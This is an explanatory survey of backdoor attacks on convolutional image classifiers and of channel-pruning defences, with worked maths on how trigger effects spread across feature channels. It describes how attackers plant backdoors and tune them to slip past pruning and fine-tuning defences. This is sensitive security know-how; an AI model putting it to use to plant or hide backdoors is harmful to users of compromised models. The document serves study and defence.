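# Backdoor triggers spread across the feature channels of convolutional networks, and how spreading affects detection

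## Backdoors, feature channels and what a defender can see

A backdoor in an image classifier is hidden behaviour that appears only when a picture contains a particular change, called the trigger. The trigger is usually a small pattern, and the classifier usually misclassifies every picture containing it as one class that the attacker chose in advance, the target class. Backdoors are a risk because few users train a network from scratch on pictures they took themselves. Most gather images from sources they cannot check, rent training from a cloud provider or download a finished model, and somebody else can plant a backdoor at any of these points.

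A convolutional network turns an image into stacks of numerical maps called feature channels. An ordinary trigger changes a few of these channels strongly, and many defences rely on finding those few. An attacker can instead spread the trigger's effect across many channels so that none stands out. Whether a defender can still detect the backdoor depends on what they have access to and how their test combines the evidence.

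### BadNets and the measures of an attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the attack that most later work uses as its baseline. They started with a standard network for reading handwritten digits. They copied some training images, added a bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies the label they wanted the network to produce. Then they retrained the network on the enlarged set without changing its architecture. The network learned to rely on the corner pattern because it reliably predicted the false label.

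Gu and his co-authors repeated the single-pixel attack for all 90 pairs of true and false digit. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without a backdoor, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. A second experiment used American traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Three backdoored networks, one for each sticker design, classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean signs ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

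Three numbers describe such an attack. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker altered. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test images without the trigger, and it is the only figure an unsuspecting user will check. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class.

Papers differ on which test images count towards the ASR. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, exclude images that already belong to the target class. The survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, counts all test images. With ten equally common classes, the broader definition gives a model with no backdoor an ASR of about 10%, so low values are hard to compare between papers, though the difference hardly matters near 100%.

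In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted BadNets in ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered 5% of the 50,000 training images, or 2,500. The backdoored network reached a clean accuracy of 93.13% and an ASR of 100%. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) reports about 92% accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained on the same dataset without a backdoor. The training schedules differ, but a clean accuracy of 93% would not give a defender reason to reject the backdoored network.

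BadNets is a dirty-label attack, which means that the altered images carry false labels. A person who looks at a frog labelled "bird" may notice the error. To test how easily such images can be found, Turner et al. hid 100 of them among the 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted examples, and ranked the whole training set by how badly that classifier did on each image. About 20 of the planted images were among the worst 300.

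Clean-label attacks avoid this by altering only images that already belong to the target class, without changing the labels. Simply stamping the pattern on these images works poorly, because the network can recognise a bird by its bird features without learning the pattern. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the target class, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one choice of target class. They then distorted the stamped images slightly, so that the label still looked right to a person but the network could learn the pattern more easily than the image's own features.

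### From a picture to 512 numbers

A colour picture enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small windows of weights, called filters, over these grids. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers under its window by its weights, sums the products within each grid, and adds those sums together to get one number. The numbers from all positions form one output channel. *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which the first input grid contributes 19 and the second 37, so the value in the output channel is 56. A layer has as many output channels as filters, and every filter takes all the previous layer's channels as input.

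According to the same chapter, training makes channels useful jointly, so each channel isn't necessarily a detector for one thing, such as an edge or a wheel. What detects an edge may be a direction across several channels. Many papers call a whole channel a "neuron", which can obscure this. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), for example, describes deleting one output channel of a convolutional layer as removing a neuron.

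After each convolution, ResNet-18 applies batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. It puts each channel on a standard scale and then lets the network choose a new one. For a value $x$ in a given channel the output is

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets the scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$. All positions in a channel share the same mean, variance, scale and offset. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. In the finished model they are stored constants, so the operation is a fixed linear rescaling.

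If a trigger raises $x$ by $d$, the mean and the offset cancel and the output rises by $\gamma d/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$. With $\gamma=1$ and $d=0.5$, the output rises by 2 in a channel whose normal standard deviation is 0.25, but by only 0.25 in a channel whose standard deviation is 2. How visible a trigger is in each channel therefore depends partly on the learned scale and the stored variance. Ioffe and Szegedy normalise every channel separately because removing the correlations between channels as well would take too much computation. Those correlations remain in the trained network, where a test that examines all channels together can use them.

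A ReLU then replaces negative values with zero. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes an architecture with four stages of 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. Shortcuts around each pair of layers add the earlier maps to the later ones channel by channel, so a change in one channel can pass through part of a stage without mixing with the other channels.

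The original version shrinks the picture sharply in its first layers, which suits large photographs. This discards too much of CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel pictures, so experimenters commonly use a first layer that shrinks the picture less and drop the pooling step after it. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) does this in a study of recovering backdoor triggers. The last stage then outputs 512 maps of 4 by 4 values.

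Global average pooling, an idea from *Network In Network* (2013), replaces each of these maps with its mean. An increase of 16 in one cell of a 4-by-4 map raises the mean by 1, and the cell's location is lost. The 512 means form the latent representation $h$. None of them can be negative, because they are averages of ReLU outputs.

The final linear layer computes a score for each class $j$ as $z_j = w_j\cdot h + b_j$, where $w_j$ is a list of 512 weights and $b_j$ is a constant. The highest score wins. Write $\delta$ for the trigger shift, the difference between the latent representations of the same picture with and without the trigger. The trigger then moves the lead of target class $t$ over class $j$ by

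$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot\delta=\sum_{k=1}^{512}(w_{t,k}-w_{j,k})\,\delta_k .$$

Suppose the target class needs to gain 10 points to win and every weight difference equals 1. One channel that rises by 10 is enough, and so are 500 channels that rise by 0.02 each. A spread backdoor can work as well as a concentrated one because the final layer adds up the contributions and gets the same total. In a real network the weight differences vary in size and sign, so an effective shift raises some channels and lowers others, though it cannot lower any channel below zero.

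### Two attackers and three tasks for the defender

A data poisoner changes some of the images, and perhaps the labels, that someone else will train on. The victim's training determines which channels respond to the trigger, and the poisoner can influence this only through the choice of images. A supply-chain attacker trains the model, or edits the weights of a trained one, before handing it over, and so has far more direct ways to spread a trigger shift across channels. Xu and colleagues list several attacks that add a penalty during training to pull the features of triggered images towards those of normal ones.

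Gu and colleagues assumed a supply-chain attacker who could change the training procedure or even set weights by hand, as long as the model passed the user's accuracy check. However, their method, BadNets, needed only altered data, and later authors usually class it as data poisoning. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, lists 12 of the attacks as pure data poisoning, 7 as requiring control of training, and 1 under both headings.

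Defenders face three different tasks. The first is to find poisoned images in an untrusted training set before training on it. This defender has the entire training set, including the poisoned images, and often a small trusted set for comparison. This access is a strong advantage, but only against data poisoning. A user who downloads a model seldom receives its training images, and if the attacker edited the weights directly, there may be no poisoned images to find.

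That user, the defender, has to judge whether the finished model contains a backdoor. The defender has the weights and usually a few clean images. The clean images provide a baseline for how much each channel normally varies, against which the defender can judge what is unusual, but they contain no examples of the trigger.

The defender's remaining task is to remove the backdoor, usually with the same materials. Defenders prune channels or train further on clean images, aiming to lower the ASR without losing much clean accuracy. Some also screen each incoming image while the model is in use, as two of the 17 defences that Xu and colleagues tested do.

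Defenses use different amounts of clean data, often more than a few images. In the same tests, two of the methods were given 5% of the training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10), and most of the others were given 1% (500 images). One pruning method used only the model's weights and no images. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes another method that needs no images. It feeds random latent vectors to the final layer and checks whether the predictions concentrate in one class.

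None of these defenders starts out with the trigger, so they can't directly compute the trigger-activated change, which is the average size of the change that the trigger causes in each channel. Researchers who planted the backdoor can compute it, but a defender can only estimate it or look for its side effects.

### Three things an attacker can spread

Papers describe backdoors as "distributed", "diffuse" or "spread" in at least three senses, and a defence that works against one kind may fail against another.

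An attacker can confine the trigger pattern to a small patch or spread it over the whole image. The black-and-white corner patch in the CIFAR-10 version of BadNets covers 3 by 3 pixels, under 1% of the image. Other attacks blend a faint picture into the whole image or warp all of it slightly. A pattern may also cover one, two or all three colour channels, which are inputs to the network and are separate from its 512 final feature channels.

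An attacker can spread the trigger shift over the feature channels, so that $\delta$ has many small entries and no large ones. This sense of spreading matters most for defences that score channels.

The third possibility is to spread the altered weights over the network. At the extreme, an attacker makes slight changes in every layer. Other attacks are much more concentrated. Xu and colleagues describe one that runs through a single neuron in each layer before the output, and Abbasi and colleagues report work in which changing one bit of one stored weight was enough.

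The number of weights a backdoor alters need not match the number of channels it shifts. A single filter in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 has 512 × 3 × 3 = 4,608 weights, and an attacker could alter all of them while shifting only one channel. Altering one filter in the first layer, however, can affect all 512 final channels, because its output feeds every filter in the next layer and spreads from there.

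Experiments support this for trained backdoors too. Gu and his co-authors used ordinary training, which can adjust weights throughout the network, yet they found three distinct groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network that responded only to the trigger. Warping attacks such as WaNet change the whole picture too faintly for a person to notice, but Xu and colleagues report that such invisible triggers can stand out more in the network's features than a plain visible patch. They conjecture that this happens because an attack that changes the pixels so little has to rely on more influential features to succeed.

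## How concentrated an ordinary backdoor is

### Trigger-activated change

A trigger shift describes one picture. To learn how strongly a channel responds to the trigger in general, researchers average over many pictures. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, defined the trigger-activated change (TAC) for this purpose. For channel $k$ of a layer it is

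$$\mathrm{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert F_k(x_i')-F_k(x_i)\rVert_2 .$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ test images, $x_i'$ is the same image with the trigger, and $F_k$ gives the channel's output map. The double bars stand for Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every position in the map.

A channel's TAC depends on where in the network it is measured. Suppose the trigger raises a single cell of a 4-by-4 map by 16 in one channel, and raises all 16 cells by 1 in another. Their TACs are 16 and 4 when measured on the maps. Global average pooling turns both changes into a rise of 1, so the two channels shift equally in the latent representation. After pooling, each channel is a single number, and its TAC is the average absolute value of $\delta_k$.

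TAC also leaves out a channel's normal variation and the final layer's weights, both of which determine how much the channel matters. A TAC of 2 is large for a channel that usually varies by 0.25 but ordinary for one that varies by 2. If a channel has the same weight for every class, the trigger can change its activation a lot without raising the target class's score relative to the others.

Computing TAC requires $x_i'$, which defenders generally can't make because they don't have the trigger, so Zheng and colleagues treat TAC as a research measure, not a defence. They used it to test a substitute, an upper bound on each channel's sensitivity to changes in the image, which a defender can compute from the weights alone.

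### Turning TAC into a degree of concentration

A list of 512 TAC values is hard to compare with another such list, so it helps to reduce each to one number. Write $a_k$ for the TAC of channel $k$. One option is to square all the values and ask what share of the total the few largest hold. Another is the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k a_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k a_k^4},$$

which works as an effective number of channels. If ten channels have equal TAC and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. It can't fall below 1 or exceed the number of channels, and doubling every value leaves it unchanged, so it measures the shape of the response and ignores its strength.

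Take two invented backdoors in a layer of eight channels. The squared values add up to 64 in both.

| Backdoor | TAC values | Share of the top two channels | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 7, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 58/64, or 91% | 64²/2,488, or 1.6 |
| Spread | 2.83 in every channel | 16/64, or 25% | 64²/512, or 8 |

In a wide layer, a channel can stand out without dominating. Suppose one of 512 channels has a TAC of 10 and all the others have a TAC of 1. The outlier would be obvious in a plot, yet it accounts for only 100/611, or 16%, of the sum of squared TACs, and the participation ratio is about 36. A defence that looks for outliers could still succeed here, but deleting that one channel might leave the backdoor working if the other 511 small changes are together enough to sustain it.

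### Evidence from ordinary attacks

Zheng and colleagues computed TAC for every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger. In some layers, a few channels had far higher values than the rest. Xu and colleagues repeated the measurement for a range of attacks, using the 512 channels of the network's last stage. The values were substantially higher than in a clean model, and a small number of channels stood out above the others.

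Such plots show which channels respond to the trigger, but a channel may respond without helping to cause the misclassification. To test whether the responding channels help cause it, Xu and colleagues set a channel's weights to zero whenever its TAC exceeded a threshold. They tried a range of thresholds on models with ten different backdoors, and for each backdoor they found a threshold at which the ASR was low and clean accuracy was still high.

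This is the best evidence that ordinary backdoors depend on their high-TAC channels and that the clean task largely does not. It is weaker evidence about how few of these channels there are. The researchers report results by threshold rather than by the number of channels deleted, so the reader cannot tell whether a backdoor occupies three channels or fifty. The results do differ for Grond, an attack the same researchers designed to spread a backdoor through the weights, because deleting its high-TAC channels also lowers clean accuracy.

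Xu and colleagues also measured concentration without using TAC or knowing the trigger. They applied FT-SAM, a defence that fine-tunes a model while limiting unusually large weights, and recorded how much the weights of each of the 512 channels changed. In all ten attacks, a few channels changed much more than the others, whereas repairing an evenly spread backdoor should have changed the channels more evenly.

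Ordinary attacks vary in how concentrated they are. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues fitted a mask that divides the latent features into those that support the correct class and those that work against it. The features working against the correct class were prominent for WaNet, for Bpp, which reduces the number of colours in the picture, and for IAD, which generates a different trigger for each image. They were less prominent for AdvDoor and Narcissus, whose triggers imitate features of the target class, and for Adap-Blend, which includes some triggered training images with correct labels.

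Concentration also doesn't guarantee that a defender will find the right channels. In the same study, fine-pruning, which deletes channels that barely activate on clean images and then fine-tunes the model, left six of twelve attacks with an ASR above 90%. TAC-guided deletion removed ten of the twelve backdoors, including at least four of those six, so low activation on clean images was a poor guide to which channels to delete.

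### Backdoors built on a single neuron

A supply-chain attacker can deliberately build a backdoor around one neuron. In *LoneNeuron*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) added a single neuron to a finished network just after the first convolutional layer. The neuron activates only when certain outputs of that layer match every bit of a secret pattern. An ordinary image should match a 32-bit pattern by chance about once in four billion times.

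The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images in every image classifier the team tested, and accuracy on clean images did not change. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, for example, had 92.59% accuracy with and without the extra neuron. The attacker has to alter the model's code, which a careful user could notice, but only 44.6% of the 199 machine-learning researchers who answered the team's survey said they inspect the code of third-party models by hand.

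LoneNeuron uses a single neuron to detect the trigger, but the trigger's effect is not necessarily concentrated. The neuron adds its output to all the first-layer maps. Liu and colleagues kept those additions about as large as the layer's normal outputs, and most of the individual values were below 0.001. The attack still worked after they pruned 99% of the neuron's output weights, so a small part of the added signal is enough. Because a change in the first layer can reach all 512 final channels, a backdoor with one detector may still produce a trigger shift across many of them.

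Relying on one detector neuron also makes the attack fragile. If a defender prunes the first-layer channels that feed the neuron, or retrains that layer so that its outputs change, the old triggers no longer activate the backdoor.

DFBA, the backdoor attack in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024), is designed to carry the signal that decides the class through a single channel all the way to the final layer. The attacker edits a trained network without using training data or changing its architecture. They choose one neuron in each layer before the output, or one filter if the layer is convolutional, and link these into a path. The first responds to the trigger patch and almost nothing else. The later ones amplify the signal and pass it on, and the last one raises the target class's score and lowers the scores of the other classes.

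The attack success rate was 100% on every dataset and model tested, including networks trained on ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, from 92.16% to 91.33% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and from 76.13% to 73.51% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. All 10,000 triggered CIFAR-10 test images activated the path in the ResNet-18, and none of the 10,000 clean ones did.

The evidence conflicts on whether such a backdoor is easy to remove. Xu and colleagues applied four pruning defences to DFBA, and each brought the ASR below 10%, which is about what guessing would give with ten classes. Cao and colleagues report that the ASR stayed high under two of the same methods. However, Cao and colleagues had adapted the path to pruning, for example by letting clean images activate it too so that it no longer looked dormant, while Xu and colleagues ran the baseline attacks with default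 settings unless they stated otherwise. The difference suggests that defences detect a concentrated backdoor by its unusual value on the score they use, and that an attacker who knows the score can make that value ordinary.

The two teams' results on fine-tuning also differ. Cao and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on clean images cannot change the path if none of those images activates it, because an inactive ReLU neuron passes back no gradient, the signal used to adjust each weight. In Xu and colleagues' tests, however, plain fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 10.10%. The proof covers only gradient updates, but many training procedures also shrink all weights slightly at every step, whatever the data, which may explain the difference.

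### Why training might favour a few channels

Data-poisoning attacks don't explicitly require the network to put the trigger in a few channels. The concentration that Xu and colleagues observed probably arises partly because the trigger is an easy shortcut. A BadNets patch looks the same in every poisoned image, whereas birds differ in pose, colour and background, and networks learn the patch much faster than the main task. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence used during training, exploits this by treating the images with the lowest loss, or training error, as likely poison.

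An easy shortcut could still end up in many channels. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, may concentrate it in fewer, because it adjusts the weights leading into a channel more strongly when later layers already rely on that channel. A channel that happens to respond to the trigger early in training can therefore strengthen faster than the others. Xu and colleagues likewise argue that backdoor training has to enlarge the weights of the channels that carry the trigger. This account is plausible, but the TAC plots can't confirm it because they show only the end of training.

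In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyze a related problem more exactly. They ask how strong a trigger must be when the attacker can alter only a few training examples, and whether the attacker benefits if the network learns its own features.

Their model has two classes of data points, each a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, moves those points by a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed trigger direction $v$, and gives them the other class's label. Since $\pi$ counts only one of two equally large classes, the overall poisoning rate is $\pi/2$. The classifier is a single quadratic neuron,

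$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2+c ,$$

which assigns a point to the target class when $f(x)$ is negative. The vector $u$ is the direction in which the neuron looks for a feature, and $\beta$ determines how strongly it reacts to that feature.

Without feature learning, $\beta$ is zero and the classifier is linear. Training on the poisoned points tilts $w$ against the trigger direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered test point is shifted by $\alpha$ along that direction, so its score falls by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha\times\alpha=\pi\alpha^2$. To keep the attack as successful when $\pi$ shrinks, the attacker must hold $\pi\alpha^2$ constant, so the required trigger strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$.

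With feature learning, Seddik and Seddik set $u$ to the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger relative to the normal variation in the data. Least-squares training then makes $\beta$ negative, with magnitude proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. On a triggered point, the squared feature $(u\cdot x)^2$ is also proportional to $\alpha^2$, so the magnitude of their product grows as $\pi\alpha^4$. The required trigger strength therefore grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many points needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong against the quadratic neuron.

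These laws hold when $\pi$ is small and the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes. The change in clean accuracy is negligible for both classifiers, of order $\pi^2$. When $\pi$ is small, the highest success rate the attacker can reach is below 100% and is the same for both. Feature learning does not raise this limit, but makes it easier to approach.

The derivation assumes that $u$ is already aligned with the trigger. To check whether training produces this alignment, Seddik and Seddik also trained $u$ together with everything else at $\pi=0.1$. The learned direction's overlap with the ideal one, where 1 means perfect alignment, was 0.95 for a moderately strong trigger and 0.64 for one four times as strong. They estimate that the $\pi^{-1/4}$ law holds once the overlap exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$, or 0.56 at this poisoning fraction, so both overlaps were sufficient.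 A fixed random direction in $d$ dimensions would typically have an overlap of only $1/\sqrt{d}$, about 0.04 when $d$ is 512.

The researchers used synthetic data and pairs of classes from three image collections, such as ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For the main test of the two laws, they replaced the pictures with 10,000 training points drawn from Gaussian distributions with each pair's estimated mean and covariance. They then searched for the trigger strength that reached an ASR of 60% or 90%. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 with feature learning and −1/2 without. In a separate comparison, a neural network that learned its features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning fraction than the same network with its features frozen.

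The advantage is easiest to measure on the synthetic data, where both classifiers had a clean accuracy of 93%. With 1% of the source class poisoned and a trigger strength of 5, the ASR was 70% with feature learning and 33% without. The gap was much larger on the handwritten digits 3 and 8. At the same poisoning fraction and a strength of 1, the ASR was 97% with feature learning and 15% without. But the feature-learning classifier was also more accurate on clean digits, at 97% against 85%, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the trigger.

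### Channels and directions

Seddik and Seddik's result explains why a network would learn a feature aligned with the trigger, but not why that feature should occupy a single channel. Their $u$ is a direction that can combine every input coordinate, and their model has only one quadratic neuron, so it cannot show how a larger network would distribute such a feature among its channels.

A direction in the 512-dimensional latent space assigns a weight to each channel. A direction along a single channel gives that channel a weight of 1 and all the others 0. The opposite extreme is a direction that weights every channel equally, at $1/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.044. A trigger shift of length 10 along this direction raises each channel by 0.44. The shift has a participation ratio of 512, the maximum, and the top channel accounts for 0.2% of the squared total.

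If we rotate the coordinates so that the first axis points along this direction, the same shift has the value 10 on the first axis and 0 on the other 511, so its participation ratio is 1. If $R$ is the rotation, replacing the final layer's weights $w_j$ with $Rw_j$ leaves every class score unchanged, because $(Rw_j)\cdot(Rh)=w_j\cdot h$. Whether a shift occupies few channels therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, and a shift that is maximally spread over the channels can still lie along a single direction.

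Channel coordinates have a special role in the network, though, because ReLU cuts off negative values channel by channel and batch normalisation rescales each channel separately. Rotating the values before these steps would generally produce a different network. Channels also matter in practice to a defender who wants to prune, since pruning removes whole channels. The concentration Xu and colleagues found is therefore informative, because training could have placed the trigger along a direction that crosses all 512 channels, but in ordinary attacks a few channels stand out.

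TAC drops the signs before averaging, so it cannot show whether a spread-out shift has a common direction. For example, with two channels and two images, the trigger in one model might shift the activations of both images by (3, 3), which is a single direction. In another model, it might shift one image's activations by (3, 3) and the other's by (3, −3), which are at right angles. Both channels would have a TAC of 3 in both models.

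## Defences that score channels one at a time

Deleting the channels with the highest trigger-activated change (TAC) disables most ordinary backdoors, but a defender can't compute TAC without the trigger. Researchers have therefore proposed substitutes that need only the weights, or the weights and some clean images. Each substitute scores every channel, and the defender prunes those with extreme scores, usually by setting their weights to zero. This can work only if the backdoor's channels have extreme scores individually.

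### Quiet channels and loud channels

Fine-pruning is based on Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's assumption that a backdoor uses spare capacity, so the channels that detect a trigger are inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. The defender then prunes these channels one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images has dropped by a set amount.

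Pruning has roughly three phases. The first channels removed respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so nothing changes. The next respond only to the trigger, so removing them lowers the ASR. Finally, pruning reaches channels that the clean task depends on, and the defender stops when clean accuracy drops.

In tests on face, speech and traffic-sign recognition, the attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply only after the defender had deleted 68% to 82% of the layer's channels. When the defender stopped at an accuracy loss of about 4%, the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The score ranks idle channels as more suspicious than the trigger's own, so the defender has to delete most of the layer's channels, many of them idle, before reaching the backdoor. A backdoor that survives the loss of two thirds of a layer may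 therefore still be concentrated in a few channels.

An attacker who expects this defence can make the trigger use channels that clean images also activate. Liu and his co-authors built such an attack, and in response they added fine-tuning on clean images after pruning.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, looked instead for channels with unusually high activations. They planted a backdoor in the older convolutional network AlexNet, which they had trained on 43 classes of German traffic signs. They compared three summaries of the last convolutional layer's activations: the sum of their absolute values (the ℓ1 norm), the square root of the sum of their squares (ℓ2) and the largest value (ℓ∞). The trigger raised the largest value the most.

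A trigger that concentrates its shift in one channel should raise the largest channel value proportionally far more than the sum. Suppose 128 channels all have the value 1, and the trigger raises one of them to 10. The sum grows by 7%, from 128 to 137, but the largest value grows tenfold. If the trigger spread the same total increase of 9 evenly across all 128 channels, the sum would also be 137, but the largest value would be only about 1.07.

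The defender reconstructs a likely trigger by optimisation to find the channels that react to it, then prunes those whose activation exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at about 32, the highest activation that clean images produce, and the defender lowers it as long as clean accuracy stays high. At a threshold of 7, the ASR had fallen from 81.6% to 48.4% and clean accuracy from 96.9% to 95.2%. Lowering the threshold to 6 reduced clean accuracy by almost four more points and still left an ASR of 43.0%. Both thresholds are far below the peak on clean images, so high activation did not clearly separate the backdoor's channels from the others.

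### Stimulating and disturbing neurons

A defender can also change a neuron's activation and watch the output. To decide whether a model contains a backdoor, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS* (artificial brain stimulation), set one neuron at a time to different levels while a clean image passes through the network. If raising a neuron's activation strongly favours the same class whatever the image, they treat the neuron as suspect and try to reconstruct a trigger that activates it. Their detection rate exceeded 90% in most tests, with only one image per class.

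Testing channels one at a time works if a single channel has enough influence. If the target class needs 10 points and 500 channels each supply 0.02 points, setting one of them to its triggered value hardly changes the output, and the defender sees nothing unusual.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, perturbed all the neurons at once. They multiplied each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, using an optimiser to find the changes within a limit $\epsilon$ that caused the most error on clean images. Under the same limit, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one. They also assigned most of the images they misclassified to the target class, even though the trigger was absent.

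Wu and Wang's explanation is that a small change to a neuron's weights and bias can activate it when it would normally be dormant. Suppose a trigger-detecting neuron has a weighted input of 1.0 and a bias of −1.1 on a clean image. The total is −0.1, so the ReLU outputs zero. A budget of 0.4 lets the weights and bias each change by up to 40%, so the weighted input can rise to 1.4 and the bias to −0.66, and the neuron outputs 0.74.

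Their defence, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), gives each neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|,|\xi|\le\epsilon}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the error on clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's number. The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second lowers the masks of the neurons that do the most damage when disturbed, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The defender then prunes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2. In networks with batch normalisation, the disturbance acts on the learned scale and offset instead, because the normalisation would cancel the effect of rescaling the weights and bias by the same factor.

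A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons by Wu and Wang's count, so 500 clean images were enough to fit the masks. The attack success rate fell below 1% for five of six attacks and to 3.98% for the sixth, while accuracy dropped by an average of 1.47 points.

However, the method can be less effective when the disturbance is stronger. Against Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture, the method pruned 233 neurons and left an ASR of 0.46% with a budget of 0.4 and one optimisation step. With ten steps, it pruned 296 neurons but left an ASR of 31.34%. The stronger disturbance made many ordinary neurons look sensitive too, so the ranking no longer identified the backdoor.

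### Unlearning, recovering and counting

In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) train the network to fail at its ordinary task before they look for the backdoor. Their method, RNP, first adjusts all the weights to increase the error on 500 clean images, until accuracy is no better than guessing. The backdoor largely survives because none of these images contains the trigger. The network then tends to assign clean images to the target class, which reveals that class to the defender.

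The defender then freezes the damaged weights and gives each filter a single multiplier between 0 and 1. An optimiser adjusts the multipliers to recover clean accuracy. Filters whose multipliers drop towards zero are suspected of carrying the backdoor, and the defender prunes them from the original network. The recovery step has to be coarser than the unlearning step. When the researchers let it adjust individual weights, it mostly reversed the damage and hardly affected the backdoor.

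Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, RNP reduced the average attack success rate from 96.3% to 5.0%, and clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. It pruned 28 filters for Blend, 41 for BadNets and 155 for FC, an attack that makes its features match clean ones. Li, Lyu and colleagues conclude that only a few neurons carry a backdoor and that complex attacks use more of them.

Those counts are a poor measure of concentration, because RNP's default rule prunes as many filters as clean accuracy allows, whether or not the backdoor uses them. The count also depends on how someone runs the defence. Wu and Wang pruned 233 neurons for Blend with ANP, while Li, Lyu and colleagues pruned 42 with the same method, and the ASR after pruning was about 0.5% in both cases.

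Pruning a fixed number of filters is more informative. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) look for filters whose weights are large compared with their importance for clean accuracy, and prune 30 of them from every model. Across ten attacks, this reduced the average ASR from 98.8% to 4.0%, although one attack, DFST, still succeeded 20.4% of the time. Removing 30 of almost 5,000 filters was therefore enough to disable most of these backdoors. The trigger could still have shifted many more than 30 channels in the final layer, because pruning a trigger detector in an early layer also removes its effect on later layers.

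### Two groups of values in one channel

In 2022, Runkai Zheng and colleagues proposed pruning channels based on their pre-activation distributions, which are the distributions of their values before the ReLU sets negative values to zero. If a channel responds strongly to the trigger, its values on a mixture of clean and triggered images should form two groups. A defender with only clean images can instead compare the channel's mean and variance on those images with the ones stored by batch normalisation. The two sets may differ because the stored ones come from the training images, including any poisoned ones.

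Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean images, and the trigger adds 5. If 10% of the training images had the trigger, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is $1+0.1\times0.9\times5^2=3.25$, which are easily distinguished from the clean values. If the trigger adds only 0.1, the stored values are 0.01 and 1.0009. With 500 clean images and one value per image, chance alone typically moves the measured mean by about 0.045, so the difference is too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

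There is some evidence for the two groups. *UNIT* (2024) compares the activations of selected ResNet-18 neurons on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images. The two sets separated in backdoored models and overlapped in a clean one. But these neurons were selected because they had been identified as responsible for the backdoor, so the result doesn't show how well the other channels separate. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that a trigger shifts a layer's activations in a similar direction for different images, which is a property of the layer as a whole.

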